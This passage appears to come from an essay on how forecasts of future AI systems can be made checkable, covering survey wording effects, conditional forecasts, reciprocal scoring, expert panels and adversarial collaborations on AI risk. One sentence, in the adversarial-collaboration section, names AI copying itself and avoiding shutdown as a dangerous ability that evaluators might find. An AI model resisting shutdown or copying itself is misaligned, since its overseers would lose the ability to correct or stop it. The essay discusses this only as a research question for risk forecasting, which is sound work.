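A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), has stricter rules. The AI must operate independently, and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. Alpöge guided Claude towards a promising approach, so his proof could count as a success under the panel's rules but not under Metaculus'.

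Even the people who run a survey can misreport what they asked. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, on a path that ends with AI surpassing the best human workers. But the experts had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out the difference, and the team has since corrected the text.

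Suppose Dana thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and expects everyone on the panel to judge the pace correctly. She should answer 25%, because that is the average share of the panel she expects to call progress rapid. Eli is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway, so he should also answer 25%.

The largest known effect of question wording comes from surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023, Grace and several colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second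 event can't come later than the first, but the forecasts put it 69 years later.

Smaller changes in a question's wording also affect the answers. Researchers tend to give later dates when asked how likely AI is to arrive by a certain year than when asked in which year the probability will reach a certain level. Opinion also moves quickly. Between two similar surveys a year apart, the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

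The three-year gap between the panel's experts and superforecasters looks small compared with these effects. Dates from different surveys are comparable only if the questions are nearly identical. Even then, a date such as 2047 depends on how researchers respond to a particular phrase more than its precision suggests.

### Do the errors run one way?

Public predictions from before 1980 put advances in AI too early, while most of the recent forecasts of AI's test results have put them too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The actual MATH score was far above what they had considered likely.

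Forecasters have also overestimated some AI trends. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 settled questions from a contest with prize money. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all 69 questions, the errors showed no clear direction. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so they may be poor evidence about AI. A 2021 analysis of 64 other AI questions had found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

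The contest's forecasts were only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, and much worse than the site's average. Questions two years ahead were no harder than those under a year ahead. This is a little surprising and may mean the forecasters had little useful information even about the near future.

People underestimate progress on benchmarks in particular because a published test gives companies a fixed target, and because algorithms improved faster than most people, including Cotra, expected. The next forecast won't necessarily underestimate progress too. Somebody in 2015 who had learned from the early failures would have added years to every AI forecast, which would have made their benchmark forecasts worse. Moving every date earlier now could fail in the same way if investment falls or present methods stop improving.

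Forecasters can also predict a milestone too late and its consequences too early. Early researchers thought of chess as a test of general intelligence, but the programs that beat the world champion could only play chess. *Understanding AI* raises the same possibility for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI, since the ability behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Some company leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI for 2026 to 2029, and *AI 2027*'s forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later.

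### Forecasts of abilities and forecasts of designs

Nearly all the scored forecasts are about what AI can do, not how it is designed. The question about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad is an example. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver level with a system that wrote formal proofs in Lean, after people had translated the problems for it. In 2025, language models reached gold level by reasoning in ordinary English. Someone who had expected the formal system to improve and win gold would have been wrong about the design, but their forecast would still have been scored as correct.

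The Dartmouth organisers and Dreyfus were both mistaken about the kind of machine that would succeed. The organisers assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Machines now use language and solve problems, as the organisers hoped, but they learned to do so from data, without anyone writing such a description. Dreyfus correctly predicted that hand-written rules would struggle, but he wrongly expected that the alternative would not be digital.

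The panel's experts also made claims about design when they explained their answers on the Millennium problems. Many who gave low probabilities thought that language models could not produce the necessary ideas and that an entirely new architecture would be needed. Those who gave high probabilities mostly expected better language models, combined with tools such as Lean, to be enough. The Riemann proof is strong evidence for the second group's view, at least for mathematics. But nobody scored these explanations, because the panel had asked only for the probability that AI would succeed.

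Forecasts of AI abilities are of limited use for judging a particular unbuilt design. Someone might correctly predict superintelligence for 2035 and be wrong about every part of its design. A design that would work might also never be built, because another kind of machine did the job first.

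## Ways to make forecasts about unbuilt systems checkable

Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence for 2050 until that year, which is too late to help anyone deciding in 2026 whether to believe it. Some forecasts take even longer to check. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely a nuclear war was within 100 years, and nobody will have the full answer until 2097. Forecasters can get part of an answer sooner in several ways, but all of them have weaknesses.

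### Early signs

Supporters of a design can write down what people should see within one to five years if their claims are true. They also have to write down what would count against the claims, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

A sign is useful only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The reader should raise the 20% to 60% if the sign appears by then and lower it to 10% if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code, gives an example of a useless sign. A forecaster called Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and wouldn't change that estimate after learning that a cyberattack had killed or injured a hundred people.

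Self-improving AI is a suitable design for this method because developers already measure parts of it. A strong version of the claim is that AI will take over most AI research, and that by 2030 progress will be at least three times as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024. Three tests could check it, with dates and thresholds that are rough judgements:

| Deadline | Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
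|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | People do the same research task with either the newest model or one from a year earlier | Those with the newest model do much better | No clear difference |
| End of 2028 | AI and human researchers attempt the same month-long, open-ended AI research projects | Judges prefer the AI's results on most projects | Judges prefer the human results on most projects |
| End of 2030 | Growth in effective compute | Some two-year period matches all the growth from 2018 to 2024 | No such period |

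METR has already piloted the comparison of two models. According to the Chinese edition of its research notes, *研究笔记*, in November 2026 METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. A large difference between the two groups in a repeat of this trial would only weakly support the claim, since models also get better when people do the research. Finding no difference would be much stronger evidence against it.

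The result of the month-long projects would depend on which ones were chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked programming tasks than on METR's usual ones. An AI that could do a month of easily checked work, or about 170 hours, might therefore manage only about a day of work like METR's usual tasks. Supporters and critics should agree on the projects before anyone runs the test.

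The effective compute test is very demanding because it requires a millionfold rise in two years, or thousandfold growth a year. At roughly tenfold growth a year, the same rise would have taken six years, from 2018 to 2024. METR, which proposed a version of this test, asks how much more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model, with about three months to adapt their methods. Nobody can easily run that experiment, so METR imagines a panel of experts who compare the models' economic value, and anyone who relies on the test would have to appoint a real panel.

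If all three results count against the claim, its supporters should give up the date of 2030, although AI might still speed up its own research later. They should also say now how much each result would change their estimate. Forecasts often change for reasons other than such results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the *AI 2027* team's median date for fully automated coding moved by about three to five years, mostly because of improvements to the team's model and less because of new evidence. Improving a model is reasonable, but unless forecasters say in advance which results would count against a forecast, outsiders can't easily tell whether it failed.

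### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast can connect a distant claim to something people will observe sooner. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted this with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of the same threefold acceleration in effective compute, this time before 2029, and then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various research abilities by 2027.

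The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that this result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, would barely change the forecasts, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

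The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the experts' median hardly moved. Someone who considers the projects good evidence should raise their estimate noticeably if AI succeeds at them. With only eight experts, the median answer may also come from a different person each time. Some participants seem to have interpreted the definition of acceleration differently, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

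The pilot was more informative about where the two groups disagree. Both groups also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including worldwide energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

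A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. If AI does not beat human researchers on the month-long projects by the deadline, the answers of 18% and 20.5% will go unscored, as would an answer of 95%. A forecaster can therefore attach a bold claim to an unlikely condition with little risk of a bad score. Asking for the probability of the condition as well helps, because that forecast can always be scored.

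Comparing two conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of compulsory face masks in a pandemic. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still expect more deaths if the government requires them, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, strict AI laws might be most likely after a serious accident, so a high forecast of harm "if strict laws pass" would not mean that the laws cause harm. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. That makes the question clearer, but if the government doesn't adopt the policy, nobody can check the forecast against what happened.

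### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the other team to aim for the truth, the best way to predict that team's forecast is to do the same.

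Rewarding forecasters for matching each other produces careful forecasts only if they expect careful work from one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing their own. But if two of them know that the third always models carefully, and that careful modelling leads everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too to win the prize.

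In 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, whom they randomly divided into three groups. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. People in one group could win $100 prizes for coming close to the real outcomes, and people in another for coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, the winners were drawn at random.

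On a standardised error measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the full range of values people considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring by outcomes.

The test was easier than the situation the method is meant for. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whose own prizes depended on real outcomes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the superforecasters were not predicting the participants in turn. The participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would have given them a good reason to look for it.

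In a second study, two teams did predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, a dozen skilled forecasters on each team estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 possible policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 with no new policy was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned less by reporting that number than by reporting one close to the other team's median.

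Reciprocal scoring rewards an error that both teams share. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was small. The risk of rewarding a shared error is probably greater for unbuilt AI designs, because skilled forecasters can all lack the same experience. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025. Reciprocal scoring would have given a participant who said 50% a worse score than one who said 2%.

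Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers without checking them and found too little evidence to recommend any yet. In one experiment, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and were less honest than people paid a fixed fee. Many of the methods are also too complicated for participants to understand. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scoring by outcomes. This limit is sensible because short-range questions with real outcomes can reveal whether a group's shared assumptions are wrong.

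### Letting a panel decide later

When an outcome cannot be measured directly, forecasters can predict how a panel of experts will vote on it, which gives a definite result even if the definition leaves room for argument. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody is going to test an AI in all of them. The institute's 2026 survey therefore asked when more than half of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists.

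If a panel votes on whether a forecast came true, the forecast is about the panel's opinion as well as about AI. The panel might be wrong, or its membership might change before the vote. Members who remain would also be judging their own forecasts.

The panel's 2025 question about rapid AI progress was also about how panellists would vote. The survey team at first misreported the answers as probabilities, and at least one respondent admitted having misread the question in the same way.

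Critics also objected to the descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, from which panellists would have to choose the best match. Even the "slow" one included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours. Someone who expected much less than this had no slower option. A member of the survey team replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, but the team agreed to mention "best match" whenever it reported the results.

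The team argued that the indirect question can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which description was correct. It also trusts the whole panel's judgment more than any one member's. These are good reasons to ask the question, but its answer is not a probability of rapid progress. One critic suggested asking first for each person's own probability and then for the panel's likely verdict. Only the second answer could be scored, but readers would learn from the first what the experts believe.

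A single careful judge can replace a panel. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted how the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would rate various claims. Van Nostrand evaluated only a random sample of them, which was enough because nobody knew beforehand which claims were in it. Forecasters could similarly predict what a chemist would conclude after studying one of Drexler's proposed reactions for six months. Those forecasts could be checked soon, but only against the chemist's opinion rather than a working assembler.

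### Opponents who look for a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study or search for evidence together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They preferred questions that would have an answer by 2030.

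The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the discussion. The estimates changed this little even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and both sides could summarise each other's arguments well.

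One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organization would find before 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

An invented example shows why good cruxes are rare. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and gives a warning sign an 80% chance of appearing. Their risk estimate would rise to 24% if the sign appeared and fall to 4% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and gives the sign a 20% chance. The sceptic's risk estimate would rise to 0.4% or fall to 0.05%. The gap between them, now about 20 points, would grow to nearly 24 if the sign appeared and shrink to about 4 if it didn't. If the true chance of the sign is 50%, halfway between their estimates, the gap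 would average about 14 points. If both had instead given the sign the same, correct chance, the average gap would not shrink. A good crux therefore has to be an event to which the two sides give different chances, but they may give similar chances to many short-range events.

The two groups did differ about the more distant future. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. No test due by 2030 can settle a disagreement like this, though it might shift if such arguments repeatedly failed or succeeded.

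The study, which also appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), produced little agreement but was still useful because it showed that some questions, including near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, were weak cruxes and not worth pursuing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) similarly found that completed adversarial collaborations usually led to a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. Its sample did not include scholars whose collaborations had collapsed, so the method may work less well than this finding suggests.

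### Bets and scorecards

Tetlock and colleagues want opponents to make reputational bets, in which they state how likely each result is and how far it would change their minds. In their example, sceptics give a 10% chance that expertise will improve forecasts of events more than 25 years ahead by a certain amount, and optimists give 50%. A neutral reader who had considered both sides equally credible should then put the probability that the optimists are right at 83% if the improvement appears and 36% if it doesn't. Bets about unbuilt AI designs should concern early signs, because waiting more than 25 years to check new forecasts would take too long to be useful.

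Independent reviewers would then fill in what Tetlock and colleagues call Lakatosian scorecards, after the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who observed that scientists protect their central beliefs by adjusting less important assumptions. The reviewers would grade how forcefully each side dismisses unwelcome results and whether its explanations lead to new, testable predictions. Someone who backs out of a bet without a testable reason would get the worst grade. Tetlock and colleagues admit that these grades are partly subjective. The threat of a bad grade also only works on people who care about their reputation with the reviewers.

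They also recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.9998), but the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. This gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a danger too confidently.

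Stating a number in advance is useful even without a formal bet. In Redwood Research's post, the author lists as a mistake having expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked tasks, when it was about 20 times longer. Byrnes could similarly name a score that would make him doubt that language models need a new algorithm if they reached it by a given year. His critics could say what a small brain-inspired program would have to do to change their minds.
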